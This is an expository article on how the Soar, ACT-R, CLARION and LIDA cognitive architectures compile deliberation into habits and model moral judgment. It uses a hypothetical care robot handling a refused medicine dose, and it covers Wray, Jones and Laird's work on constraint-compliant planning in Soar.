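The care robot's look-ahead ended in a preference for leaving because the medicine could wait an hour and notifying the nurse would disclose the refusal. In this version of the example, the robot's rules fix the order in which it evaluates the two options. The procedure in *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, applies to this case as follows.

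1. Soar starts from the rule that created the preference. That rule compared two scores, which exist only in the substate, so Soar looks for the rules that produced them.
2. The score for notifying depended on the patient having refused. The refusal is a fact in the topstate, so it becomes a condition of the new rule.
3. The score for leaving depended on the medicine tolerating an hour's delay. If that information is also in the topstate, it becomes another condition.
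4. Soar makes the preference the action of the new rule. It replaces the particular patient and medicine with variables, unless the reasoning relied on who or what they were.

Under the new rule, leaving is better than notifying if a patient has refused a dose, the medicine can wait an hour, and both actions are candidates. At the next such refusal, the rule fires in the proposal phase along with all the other matching rules. The decision procedure removes notifying, so no tie arises and the robot leaves.

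What Soar learns depends on the impasse. Laird explains that ties and conflicts lead to rules that evaluate operators, as here, while a state no-change impasse leads to rules that propose new ones. If the agent had to work out how to carry out an operator, such as finding the nurse, it learns rules for carrying it out. Huffman and Laird point out that a substate can include inductive steps, which go beyond what the agent strictly knows, and that chunking will summarise those too. A guess about what patients generally want can therefore become a rule that the agent applies without further deliberation.

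Chunking is off by default. With chunking off, Soar still builds a temporary rule for each result but deletes it once the rule's conditions no longer match, so the robot would reason through every refusal again.

### More general rules, and what "correct" means

Older versions of chunking recorded only the facts that had matched, with their exact values, so the rules they learned were often too narrow to be much use. The manual describes a subtraction agent that learned a rule for taking 7 from 0 when the next two digits to the left in the top row were 0 and then 5. The agent had to learn another rule for any other digits.

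The current version, explanation-based behavior summarization, also records which parts of each matched rule were variables, which were fixed values, and what limits the rule placed on them. Soar follows these through the chain of reasoning to tell which values mattered. The equivalent new rule covers any column that has to borrow across a zero. It keeps the comparisons the reasoning relied on, such as the top digit being smaller than the bottom one. The old system learned 1,263 rules for this agent, and the new one learns 8.

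The aim is to learn the most general rule that is still correct. The Soar manual uses "correct" narrowly to mean that a learned rule gives exactly the results that the original reasoning would have given, whether or not that reasoning was good.

Even by this standard, a learned rule can omit a check that the robot made. In the look-ahead, the robot retrieved the medicine's record from memory into the substate. Soar treats such information as local to the substate, so the permitted delay does not become a condition of the rule. The resulting rule would make the robot prefer leaving whatever the medicine, even if it can wait only thirty minutes. Keeping retrieved information local is useful elsewhere, because an agent can recall an instruction into a substate, follow it, and learn a rule that works without the instruction. The care robot's designer, though, should have the robot retrieve the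 record in the topstate or read the label, since sensor data arrive in the topstate anyway.

A check for something absent is just as fragile. A designer might write "if nothing marks this dose as critical, leaving is safe". If the mark would have appeared in the substate, Soar leaves the test out of the learned rule, because it cannot determine which facts in the state above kept the mark from appearing. Soar can reject rules learned this way, but that filter is off by default, and turning it on stops all learning in some agents. By default, Soar also leaves out the preferences that guided the choice of operators within the substate, so a check for a critical dose in one of those preferences is lost too.

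### Why chance and numeric preferences block chunking

Soar does not keep a learned rule if the reasoning behind it depended on an operator chosen at random or by numeric preferences. When a choice in a substate depends on chance, the result might differ next time, and a fixed rule cannot reproduce that variation.

There is also a practical reason. Laird (2006) reports in *Extending Learning in Soar* that chunking needed revision when Soar acquired reinforcement learning, because compiling a chance decision can lock in poor behaviour very early. Suppose the robot has two ways of judging a refusal in a substate, with learned values of 0.61 and 0.60, and happens to use the first. If Soar made the outcome a permanent rule, the robot would stop trying the second way and never find out if it was better. Laird has since proposed allowing such rules once the agent has enough experience to make them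 very probably correct.

Taken literally, the restriction would also have blocked learning in the robot's original look-ahead, because Soar picked at random which option to simulate first. The order didn't affect the scores, but the chunking example still needed a fixed order to satisfy the restriction.

The restriction applies to decisions made along the way, not to numbers that the substate returns as results. If the robot's reasoning ends in a numeric preference, chunking can learn a rule with that number as its starting value, so one episode of deliberation can prevent the next tie. Later rewards then adjust the number.

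### What chunking saves and what it costs

Building a rule takes time, and so does checking on every later cycle whether it applies. Laird reports that in tests by Mazin Assanie, who developed the current version, the overhead of building rules was minimal and the performance gains were much larger. Laird's overview gives no figures. According to the manual, a single learned rule replaces hundreds of rule firings in some real-world agents.

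The second drawback has a longer history. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks* describes how testing a learned rule can take so much computation that an agent gets slower as it learns. Suppose a rule mentions a patient, a nurse and a medicine without saying how they are connected. On a ward with 30 patients, 10 nurses and 50 medicines, there are 15,000 combinations to consider. Soar tries to put the conditions with few possible matches first, which reduces the number of partial matches.

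These all measure speed. A rule that makes the robot leave too readily would count as a success by them, because leaving at once is faster than thinking about it.

### Production compilation in ACT-R

ACT-R's equivalent of chunking is production compilation, which merges two rules that fire one after the other. Suppose one rule responds to a patient's refusal by requesting advice from declarative memory, and a second carries out the retrieved advice, which is to leave and return later. ACT-R merges the two into "if the patient has refused, leave and return later", which no longer needs the retrieval. As Laird explains, ACT-R merges rules only where the combined computation is deterministic. Neither Soar nor ACT-R compiles away interactions with the outside world, so if the robot asks the patient a question between two steps, no merged rule will skip the question.

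The merged rule starts with a low utility, so the robot keeps consulting its memory for a while. Each time the same pair fires in sequence, ACT-R recreates the merged rule and raises its utility. Suppose the merged rule's utility starts at 0, the rule that consults memory has a utility of 10, and each repetition closes a fifth of the remaining gap. With the noise setting s at 1, the merged rule would win 9% of the time after five repetitions, 32% after ten and 48% after twenty.

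The merged rule can then overtake the original in utility because it reaches any reward sooner, and ACT-R subtracts elapsed time from rewards. If skipping the retrieval saves 0.35 seconds, the merged rule's utility eventually settles 0.35 higher. At this noise level, the robot would still consult its memory after about 44% of refusals. With less noise, it would do so less often.

Soar can learn a rule from a single episode and then apply it every time. This is efficient, but apparently not how people usually learn. Laird notes that modelling human procedural learning closely required a modified Soar, in which the agent had to learn a rule several times before using it. The slower method would be useful in a care robot because one odd case could not permanently set its behaviour. However, repetition protects only against odd cases. If a robot using ACT-R reasons badly in the same way twenty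 times, that reasoning will become a habit too.

### CLARION's two directions

CLARION extracts rules from successful actions, whether or not any reasoning came before them. As Sun and colleagues describe it, if the implicit network chooses an action that meets a criterion for success, the explicit level gains a rule that recommends the same action in that situation. When the rule succeeds again, CLARION may widen its condition to cover more situations. When it fails, CLARION should narrow the condition to exclude the case. The decision depends on information gain, roughly how much better one version of the condition separates successes from failures than another. CLARION can also delete rules.

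Suppose the network has made the robot leave after eight refusals of a vitamin tablet, and each time all went well. The robot now has a rule for vitamins and might extend it to all medicines. As a simple stand-in for information gain, we can score both rules with the ratio CLARION uses for a rule's benefit, (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures). The vitamin rule scores 9/10, or 0.90. The robot has also left after two refusals of a critical medicine. If both count as failures, the rule for all medicines scores 9/12, or 0.75, so the robot keeps the vitamin rule as it is.

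If the rewards depend only on the patient being calm and nobody disclosing anything, both count as successes. The broad version then scores 11/12, or 0.92, and the robot extends its rule to medicines that patients cannot safely miss.

Top-down learning goes in the other direction, from explicit rules to the networks, and is the closer equivalent of a resolved problem becoming a habit. When the robot follows a rule, the network still learns from the reward, just as it does when the network selects the action. If the rewards are good, the network becomes more likely to select that action too. A designer can also train a network directly, as Sun and colleagues did in their simulation of Metcalfe's puzzle solvers, using the same knowledge they had written as rules.

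Suppose the robot first decides to leave by running several steps of inference. After many well-rewarded visits, its network gives leaving a high value as soon as the robot observes a refusal. The robot can then act without inference, so its supervisor has no weak conclusions to detect. Nobody can read this habit off the network as they could read a rule in Soar or ACT-R.

### The compiled moral mistake

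The robot may lose a check or, worse, may never have made it. Suppose the designer of its reasoning rules considered privacy and pressure on patients, but forgot that some doses are critical. On Monday a patient refuses a vitamin tablet. The robot compares leaving with notifying the nurse, finds that only notifying breaks a norm, and leaves. The decision is acceptable. On Tuesday another patient refuses the medicine that prevents her seizures.

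In Soar, the rule learned on Monday tests only for a refusal and the two candidates. It also matches on Tuesday, so no impasse arises and the robot leaves at once. By the manual's definition the rule is correct, because the original reasoning would also have led the robot to leave. Chunking is a form of explanation-based learning, and *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird et al., 1990) identifies the underlying weakness of such methods, which is that they must start from complete and correct knowledge. Few designers would claim that their account of when to respect a refusal is complete and correct.

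So chunking did not cause the mistake, since the robot would have left on Tuesday even if it had deliberated, but it does make the mistake harder to repair. If the designer notices the problem on Wednesday and adds a check for critical doses to the rules used in the substate, the robot will still leave, because it no longer enters that substate. The improvement that cut 1,263 rules to 8 also made the rules more general, so a mistaken rule can affect more patients.

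ACT-R gives the designer more time to correct the advice in the robot's memory. After one refusal, the merged rule is still too weak to be selected, so the robot will almost certainly consult its memory again and find any correction. After twenty refusals, it would do so only about half the time.

CLARION might learn the distinction without the designer supplying it. Its extracted rules refer to features of the situation, so if the robot can perceive that a medicine is critical, failures can teach it to exclude critical medicines from a rule. Soar's chunking would not discover this, because it summarises reasoning and does not compare outcomes. But CLARION can learn from such a failure only after a patient has gone without a critical medicine, and only if the robot's rewards reflect the harm.

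### Bringing a habit back under review

*Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* describes chunking as "a form of permanent goal-based caching", which means Soar stores an answer and never checks whether it is out of date. Laird (1988) explains in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* that chunking neither changes nor examines existing rules. He proposes correcting the agent's decisions while leaving the faulty rule in place.

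For the care robot, a designer could add a rule that ranks notifying above leaving when a medicine is critical, the opposite of the learned rule's ranking. Because a further reminder has already been rejected, the two rankings eliminate both remaining options and cause a conflict impasse, which makes the robot deliberate again. If its reasoning now includes the missing check, it can reject leaving, and chunking will store that rejection as a new rule. The old rule still fires, but Soar removes rejected operators before it compares the rest.

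Somebody still has to notice the problem. Laird, Yager and colleagues describe Robo-Soar in *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*. Robo-Soar controls a robot arm and corrects its knowledge when a person tells it which features of a situation are relevant. A nurse could likewise tell the care robot that it matters whether a dose is critical. Soar can also record how it learned each rule and pause after learning one, so a person can see which conditions are missing. Soar's ability to forget learned rules that it rarely uses helps less, because a rule about refusals may fire every day.

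In ACT-R, a bad outcome can restart deliberation without anyone's help. Suppose the habit of leaving has a utility of 10 and the rule that consults memory has a utility of 9.65. At a learning rate of 0.2, a single reward of −10 lowers the habit's utility to 6, and the robot then consults its memory about 93% of the time. But this lowers the habit's utility for vitamins as much as for critical medicines, and if the advice in memory has not changed, the robot will relearn the same habit.

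CLARION can narrow or delete a rule that fails, and its supervisor can shift control between the levels when performance drops. But if the rule has already trained the network, the network will still favour leaving after the rule is deleted, and the next visit that counts as a success could produce the same rule again. A designer would also have to correct the rewards, or add a rule that blocks leaving when a dose is critical.

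Preventing such a habit is easier than undoing it. Soar lets a designer turn chunking off for chosen substates, so the robot could learn its routes through the hospital and still reason from scratch each time it considers disclosing a refusal. The manual describes this control as a practical aid, not part of the theory of Soar. The extra seconds of thought seem a small drawback for a care robot.

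## Models of moral judgment built on CLARION and LIDA

Researchers have used two general architectures to model moral judgment. Ron Sun and a colleague used CLARION to explain how people judge moral dilemmas. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, used LIDA, an architecture in which ideas compete for attention, to describe how an agent could work through a moral problem. In both models, a conflict between considerations can change the agent's conclusion, and in LIDA it also prolongs deliberation, but conflict does not seem to start the deliberation in either.

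### Emotion against reason

Much of the human evidence comes from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people accept diverting it. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people reject this, although the numbers are the same.

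The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference as a conflict between emotion and reason. The thought of pushing the man provokes a quick negative feeling, which leads to a deontological judgment that the act is wrong whatever good it does. Slower reasoning about harms and benefits leads to a utilitarian judgment in favour of saving the five. Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, summarise the evidence for this theory before arguing against it. People took longer to approve of the harm than to reject it in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, but not in impersonal ones. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in emotion, judged both kinds of dilemma alike and mostly favoured saving more people.

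In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) narrowed down what makes pushing different by studying "personal force", which is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. Pushing a man involves personal force, but pressing a button that drops him onto the track does not. They found that the effect of personal force on people's judgments depended entirely on intention.

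### Two models in CLARION

In *Moral Judgment, Human Motivation, and Neural Networks*, Sun (2013) argued that a model of human motivation can do much to explain moral judgment. In *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, Bretz and Sun (2018) compared this approach with the emotion–reason theory by building a CLARION model of each.

*How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews nine implementations, describes how the two models differ. Model 1 follows the emotion–reason theory, in which fast emotional judgments compete with slower calculation, and uses CLARION's action-centred and reasoning subsystems. Model 2 drops this strict division and lets implicit and explicit processes interact, with the person's motives influencing both.

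In CLARION, motives affect a judgment through the goal that the supervisor selects. As Sun describes it, the agent then chooses an action that suits both that goal and the situation. According to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), a pretrained neural network sets the baseline strength of each drive based on personality. Two agents with the same rules but different personalities could therefore judge the same case differently. The review also describes emotion in CLARION as spanning both levels, with an unconscious reaction and an appraisal that may be conscious, so the architecture does not place emotion on one side and reason on the other.

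An example with invented numbers illustrates this, using the goal scores that CLARION's supervisor computes. Suppose the drive to nurture has a strength of 0.8 in both versions of the footbridge case. The honour drive, which favours obeying social norms, has a strength of 0.9 when the agent would have to push the man and 0.4 when it would press a button. The goal of saving the five has a relevance of 0.8 to nurture and 0.1 to honour. The goal of harming nobody has a relevance of 0.3 to nurture and 0.9 to honour.

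| Case | Score for saving the five | Score for harming nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73 | 0.24 + 0.81 = 1.05 |
| Pressing the button | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60 |

The agent rejects pushing but accepts pressing the button because one drive is weaker when the button is used. The same procedure produces both judgments, and both levels contribute to each.

The simulated agents rated how acceptable it was to, for example, push a person onto the tracks or press a button that dropped him there. Bretz and Sun compared the agents' ratings and response times with human data. Sun's 2016 book *Anatomy of the Mind* also contrasts two models of moral judgment. According to its contents list at Barnes & Noble, the book covers human data on personal force, intention and cognitive load (the effect of a second task that takes up some of a person's attention).

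According to Hajdas, Model 2 captured all the main features of the human pattern, while Model 1 reproduced only part of it and did not match the data on impersonal dilemmas. Bretz and Sun say their motivational theory explains both the data originally used to support the emotion–reason theory and a wider range of findings.

This is good evidence that a model of moral judgment does not need separate emotional and rational systems. It is weaker evidence against Greene's theory, because Model 1 is only one way of implementing that theory and was built by the theory's critics. A model with several drives also tends to have more settings to adjust, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) also notes that, by CLARION's own account, its coverage of motivation is rudimentary.

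Neither model seems to use conflict to trigger deliberation. When CLARION's levels disagree, it immediately chooses between their candidates or combines them. In Model 1, the conflict itself produces the judgment. In Model 2, competing drives change the scores of the goals and can also change the weight each level gets. If the scores were nearly equal, the agent would look for more information or think of another option only if a designer added a rule for that, perhaps using the supervisor's thresholds for weak conclusions.

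Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, divides the mind in a way that may suit these architectures better. One process values actions from past experience, and the other values outcomes using a causal model. CLARION's Q-values fit the first process, and inference about consequences or look-ahead in a Soar substate fits the second. On this view, the footbridge case is hard because pushing people usually turns out badly, even though it would save lives here. A care robot could have the reverse problem. If calling a nurse has nearly always gone well, the robot will assign the call a high value, even when this patient has a good reason to keep her refusal private.

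### Proposals and objections in LIDA

The computer scientist Stan Franklin and his group developed LIDA, which implements global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed this theory to explain what consciousness does. Many specialised processes run in parallel, and groups of them, called coalitions, compete for a workspace that holds very little at once. The theory's central claim is that the winning content becomes available to all the other processes, which can then help decide what to do.

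Wallach and colleagues describe a repeating cycle of about 300 milliseconds. Cycles overlap, so five to ten can occur each second.

1. The agent builds a model of its current situation from its senses and memory.
2. Small programs called attention codelets each pick out part of that model and form a coalition around it. One coalition wins, and LIDA broadcasts its content.
3. The broadcast activates action templates that fit the situation, and LIDA selects one action.

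In LIDA, feelings influence both the competition for attention and the choice of action. LIDA represents each feeling as a node with a positive or negative value, and a strong feeling makes the coalition containing it more likely to win the competition. If the care robot represented the patient's distress this way, it might attend to the distress rather than the medicine schedule.

Most actions, including most that involve moral values, take a single cycle. For harder cases, Wallach and colleagues adapt William James's 1890 account of how people make decisions. Some attention codelets propose an action, others object to it, and others support it. In their example, an employee thinks of copying the company's expensive Photoshop software onto a home computer. Because the employee associates copying with stealing, the proposal cues the rule "thou shalt not steal" from memory, and an objector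 brings it to attention. A supporter then brings up the fact that the employee would use the software for work, an objector brings up its use for personal projects, and so on.

In the care robot, a proposer might suggest notifying the nurse about the refused dose. An objector would object on grounds of the patient's privacy, and another proposer would suggest leaving and returning later. Unlike Soar's look-ahead, this exchange does not require the robot to examine every candidate. If nothing brings the permitted delay to attention, the robot may leave without considering it.

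The exchange starts before any objection, when a proposal reaches the workspace and activates a template for deliberate choice, which sets up a timer. LIDA can also act without this exchange. When it does deliberate first, Wallach and colleagues attribute this to novelty. A new situation does not fit the agent's habits, so proposals and objections come to mind. This resembles Soar's state no-change impasse, in which no usable operator is available, more than a tie or conflict impasse.

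Repetition then turns the outcome into a habit. Copying software can become automatic where the licence permits it, but only after the agent has deliberately chosen to copy it at least once. Rules can also become automatic. If the agent often applies the rule against copying unlicensed software, LIDA may form a node for the rule and link that node to negative feelings. The node then stops proposers from suggesting the copy. But if the privacy objection had blocked the care robot's call to the nurse often enough, the robot might no longer propose calling her even when the medicine was critical.

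### The timer that ends the exchange

The timer starts when a proposal comes to attention. An objection stops and resets it, and support or a new proposal starts it again. If the timer runs out, the proposed action competes for selection with a high activation and will almost certainly win unless there is an emergency. This delay allows objections to arise before the robot acts. ACT-R and CLARION do not include such a delay by default.

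An agent could go back and forth between two proposals forever, so LIDA has several ways to end the exchange. Each time a codelet brings its idea to attention, the codelet's activation falls, which makes it less likely to win again. The timer also runs for slightly less time after each restart. A separate codelet can track a deadline and speed up the process as the deadline approaches. A metacognitive process could also stop the exchange and pick an option.

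Suppose the proposal to notify the nurse starts with an activation of 0.9 and the privacy objection with 0.6. Each loses a fifth of its activation whenever it comes to attention, and neither can do so below 0.25. The objection comes to attention four times, at 0.60, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.31, then falls to 0.246 and can't return. The proposal is still at 0.37 on its fifth appearance, so the timer runs out and the robot tells the nurse.

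Nobody has answered the objection in this example. The patient has as much reason to want privacy as she had at the start, but repetition has weakened the codelet that represents this reason. Impatience, which shortens the timer at each restart, makes the problem worse. If the timer starts at two seconds and each restart shortens it by a fifth, the first period allows 10 to 20 cycles in which an objection could appear. The fifth lasts about 0.8 seconds and allows only four to eight.

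Wallach and colleagues consider the decay useful because it lets strong proposals overcome weak objections, while strong rules outlast weak proposals and force the agent to find more creative ones. This seems reasonable if activation reflects the strength of the moral reasons, but it also reflects feelings and past experience. Wallach and colleagues accept that time pressure may force an inadequate decision. A designer could exempt objections based on consent or serious harm from the decay, but the agent would then need another way to decide when every option meets such an objection.

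### What Franklin's group built

LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new posts for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. In 2010, parts of LIDA were running and others existed only as designs. Wallach and colleagues wrote that their paper gave the first full account of LIDA's decision process. They use the Photoshop dialogue as an illustration and report no experiment in which LIDA carried it out.

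Some of the missing parts matter for ethics. Nobody had implemented the metacognitive process that could stop an exchange, or designed the mechanism for learning what to attend to. LIDA had no theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and intend. Someone would also have to design codelets that detect morally relevant facts, such as a pained expression. If no codelet detects signs that the patient is frightened, the robot cannot raise her fear as an objection.

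Madl and Franklin's later simulation of patient care covered much less. According to Hajdas, its agents could decide whether to finish feeding a patient when they heard an urgent or a non-urgent call. The agents followed simple constraints because Madl and Franklin considered fuller ethical theories too difficult to implement. Madl and Franklin left integrating LIDA's deliberate decision-making to future work and reported no formal evaluation. In 2025, *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* still described LIDA as partly implemented and its treatment of motivation as conceptual.

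### Does conflict set off moral reasoning?

Christensen and Gomila argue that it does. Their opening example is a kidnapping in Germany in 2002. The police had caught the kidnapper but could not find the 11-year-old victim, and feared he would freeze to death. After long deliberation, a senior officer ordered a subordinate to threaten the suspect with torture. The threat led them to the boy, whom the kidnapper had already killed, and a court later convicted both officers. The duty to save a child clashed with the duty not to threaten torture, but the stakes were also extreme and the situation was unfamiliar, so we can't tell from this case which of these made the officers deliberate.

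The experimental evidence comes from a 2014 study by Christensen, Gomila and others. They revised Greene's dilemmas to control for whether the harm was personal, intended and avoidable, and whether it benefited the person making the choice. Participants rated each action from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). They answered quickly at both ends of the scale and more slowly in the middle, whether or not the harm was personal. A second group found personal and impersonal dilemmas equally arousing, although more arousing dilemmas received more deontological judgments.

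These results count against the emotion–reason theory, which predicts that people should be slow to approve of a personal harm. Other findings also count against it. Ugazio and colleagues found that disgust made people's judgments more deontological but anger made them more utilitarian, so emotion can shift judgments either way. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed Greene's data and found that the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas disappeared once they removed some poorly designed items. *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) disputes their conclusion, but *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (Dale and Gawronski) reports that many cognitive scientists have rejected Greene's theory on empirical grounds.

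The positive claim, that conflict triggers reasoning, has less support. The 2014 study measured how long people took, not what they did in that time. Someone weighing two nearly equal options may need longer without starting a new kind of reasoning, and Christensen and Gomila themselves argue that fast and slow judgments come from one process. Their graph also plots average ratings, so a dilemma could average 4 because each participant was torn or because half answered 1 and half answered 7. The evidence therefore fits LIDA's account, in which objections prolong an exchange that has already begun, at least as well as it fits a conflict trigger.

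People may also deliberate because a lot is at stake. In *Resource rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas. The higher the stakes, the more people used an effortful way of deciding instead of following a general rule. The evidence that large language models do the same was mixed. Deliberating when the stakes are high could help a care robot, which might otherwise treat a patient's refusal of critical medicine as routine. But the robot would have to estimate the stakes before it deliberated, and a quick estimate could be wrong.

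### Reproducing human judgments and making good ones

Bretz and Sun wanted to explain how people judge, so they count a model as successful if it makes the same distinctions as people, including any mistaken ones. Hajdas found that other researchers who model human morality also accept poor moral behaviour from a model if it matches the data. A hospital would use a different standard. CLARION's simulation of stereotyped errors succeeded because it misidentified tools as guns in the way people do, but nobody would want a robot to make the same mistakes.

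It is less clear whether people are making a mistake when personal force influences their judgments. Dale and Gawronski explain that Greene considers personal force morally irrelevant and concludes that deontological judgments influenced by it are somewhat unreliable. If he is right, Model 2's success in reproducing the effect of personal force would make it a worse moral guide. But the irrelevance of personal force is a moral premise that response times and brain scans cannot establish. Someone who thinks it matters how a person kills could accept all of Greene's data and reject his conclusion. Bruni, Mameli and Rini examine the wider claim that psychology and neuroscience can improve moral judgment in *The Science of Morality and Its Normative Implications*.

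There are still good reasons to learn from people. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* starts from the observation that human moral decisions are often remarkably robust, partly because people use both moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning. An agent that reasons in a familiar way may also be easier to understand. But Wallach and colleagues say that humanlike machinery is not enough. They call LIDA "morally neutral" and warn that an agent built on it could act on strong impulses without considering other people's needs.

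Testing whether an agent makes good judgments is harder than testing whether its judgments match people's. None of the nine implementations that Hajdas reviewed used a standard benchmark. Six aimed to build artificial moral agents, but only one of those included a dedicated validation study. In that study, 64 people rated how ethical, persuasive and engaging a conversational agent seemed. These ratings measure people's opinions of the agent, which may differ from how well it treats them.

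Suppose a survey found that 80% of nurses would tell a colleague about a patient's refusal and 20% would keep it private. A robot that randomly disclosed 80% of identical refusals would match the survey. The hospital would still have to decide whether such refusals should be disclosed, and a robot that always followed the hospital's decision would match the survey less closely.

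## How Soar agents handle conflicting norms

A hospital robot that is meant to follow the hospital's rules, and not just match a survey, must handle many rules at once, including rules that conflict. Robert Wray, Steven Jones and John Laird, at the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor, Michigan, have worked on this problem mainly in Soar. In their first prototype, an impasse starts deliberation about a conflict. In their second, deliberation starts when a plan fails or when a check written by the designers triggers it. Their latest work proposes a detector for unfamiliar conflicts, but they have not built it.

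### Why real constraints are messy

Wray, Jones and Laird use "constraint" for anything that should limit an agent's choices, including laws, manners and moral demands. Their 2023 paper, *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, contrasts driving with Sudoku, in which the player can see the whole puzzle, every rule has one meaning, and the rules never conflict.

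Driving is different in each respect. "Use caution near pedestrians" depends on what counts as "caution" and "near". "Do not pass on the right" generally applies only in countries where people drive on the right, but this condition is not in the rule's wording. Student drivers in the US learn to stay three seconds behind the car in front, but most cars have no instrument that displays that gap, so the driver has to keep estimating it.

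An agent can also violate a constraint without doing anything, as when another car cuts in and leaves the driver breaking the three-second rule. Braking sharply would restore the gap soonest, but in heavy traffic it is probably better to hold the speed and let the gap grow. Wray and colleagues conclude that an agent must sometimes knowingly violate a constraint and repair the violation when it can. This works for following distances, but less well for the care robot, which cannot undo a disclosure.

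### Five steps from a written rule to a decision

Wray and colleagues break the task into five steps, which would look like this for the care robot.

1. **Internalization.** The robot translates an external rule, such as the hospital's confidentiality policy, into concepts it can represent.
2. **Context mapping.** It picks out the constraints that may apply to its present situation. The policy may not mention refused medicine, so the robot has to recognise that a refusal is confidential.
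3. **Grounding.** It connects each constraint to particular people and things, in this case the patient, her refusal and the nurse on duty.
4. **Selection.** It weighs its options against both its goals and the grounded constraints.
5. **Conflict mitigation.** If the constraints favour different options, it either chooses one of them anyway or looks for a new one. It might rank the constraints, ignore some of them, or plan again.

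This process can add options as well as remove them, whereas applying a rule in Sudoku only removes them. For example, if the robot can't tell whether a rule about critical doses applies, grounding can propose reading the label.

The 2023 prototype covers the last three steps. It extends an existing Soar agent that learns tasks from a human instructor. The agent represents a grounded constraint as a goal, such as keeping its speed below the limit, and uses its existing planner to look for a plan that meets all its goals. It then expresses its evaluations of the plans as Soar preferences. If it has grounded a constraint only partly, an ordinary preference, rather than an impasse, leads it to favour actions that would supply the missing information.

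An impasse starts the fifth step, conflict mitigation. In Wray and colleagues' example, a driver is taking someone to hospital in an emergency. The speed limit and the duty to preserve life lead to conflicting preferences about how fast to drive, so Soar reaches an impasse. To resolve the conflict, the agent needs further knowledge, such as that a life matters more than a speed limit, and it can ask its instructor for it. The researchers call the prototype limited and preliminary, and they report no measurements of how well it resolves conflicts.

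Soar already has impasses, so using them as the trigger requires no new mechanism. But the trigger depends on earlier steps. If the care robot's context mapping fails to recognise that the confidentiality policy covers refusals, no preference will count against telling the nurse, and no conflict will arise. A conflict can also disappear at the last step. As in the care-robot case, Soar would select an uncontested third plan without an impasse, such as stopping to wait for an ambulance, even if waiting was the worst of the three.

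### Duty or cost in a warehouse

Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, describe a version that runs through all the steps in Soar, though with what they call placeholder solutions for each. For internalization, a person writes the constraint in a special language and Soar stores it in declarative memory, so the agent does not have to interpret a law or policy itself. Their experiment examines how planning changes when the same norm is treated as a duty or as a cost.

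A simulated robot patrols a maritime warehouse laid out as a grid of cells. It has to visit a set share of the cells along the walls and return to its starting point within a set number of moves. Crates block its way, and crossing a cell with a barrel takes twice as long as crossing an empty one. The norm is that the robot should avoid entering a cell where a person is standing.

The robot plans with A*, a standard search method that ranks partial routes by

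f = g + h

where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true cost. For the patrol, h is essentially the number of wall cells still to visit or the distance back to the start, whichever is larger. If the robot has made 12 moves, has 10 wall cells left to visit and is 6 cells from the start, then h is 10 and f is 22.

Each ethical frame changes one line of this algorithm. Under the duty frame, which Jones and Wray call deontological, entering an occupied cell is as illegal as entering a crate. Under the cost frame, which they call utilitarian, the robot may enter the cell, but doing so adds a penalty, c, to g. In their simplest example, going around a person costs 4 and going through costs 2 + c. If c is 1, going through costs 3, so the robot goes through. If c is 3, going through costs 5, so it goes around.

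The frames were tested in two layouts. In the "consensus" layout, a short detour avoids everyone, and the cost-based robot takes it if c is above 4. In the "dilemma" layout, the detour is long, so the robot takes it only if c is above 8 and there are enough moves.

Both frames can produce poor behaviour. If avoiding people takes 30 moves and the limit is 29, the duty-based robot has no acceptable plan. If the penalty c is low, the cost-based robot enters an occupied cell even when it has moves to spare. Jones and Wray therefore added a second stage of reasoning, which they call metacognition. When the duty-based robot cannot find a plan, it allows itself to disturb one more person and searches again. When the cost-based robot's plan enters an occupied cell, c is 4 or less, and the robot has spare moves, it plans again with c set to 5. It adopts the new plan if that plan still completes the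 patrol.

| Layout | Frame | Soar decisions | Avoids people | Completes patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Duty | 5,055 | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus | Cost, c = 2 | 587 | No | Yes |
| Consensus | Cost, c = 9 | 5,915 | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus | Cost, c = 2, with metacognition | 6,928 | Yes | Yes |
| Dilemma | Duty | 3,639 | Yes, by not moving | No |
| Dilemma | Cost, c = 5 | 1,448 | No | Yes |
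| Dilemma | Cost, c = 9 | 14,654 | No | Yes |
| Dilemma | Duty, with metacognition | 3,913 | No | Yes |

In the dilemma, the second stage added only 274 decisions to the duty-based robot's search and let it complete a patrol it would otherwise have failed. The cost-based robot made ten times as many decisions with a penalty of 9 as with a penalty of 5, but it completed the patrol by disturbing people both times. A designer who raises the penalty as a precaution may therefore get a slower robot that behaves no better.

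These numbers are also relevant to a central idea in Greene's theory, that people follow duties quickly and calculate consequences slowly. Jones and Wray treat duty and cost as two kinds of knowledge that the same planner can use. In the consensus layout, the duty-based robot needed almost nine times as many decisions as the robot with a penalty of 2, because a route that avoids people is harder to find. It was a little faster than the robot with a penalty of 9, because it never considered routes through people.

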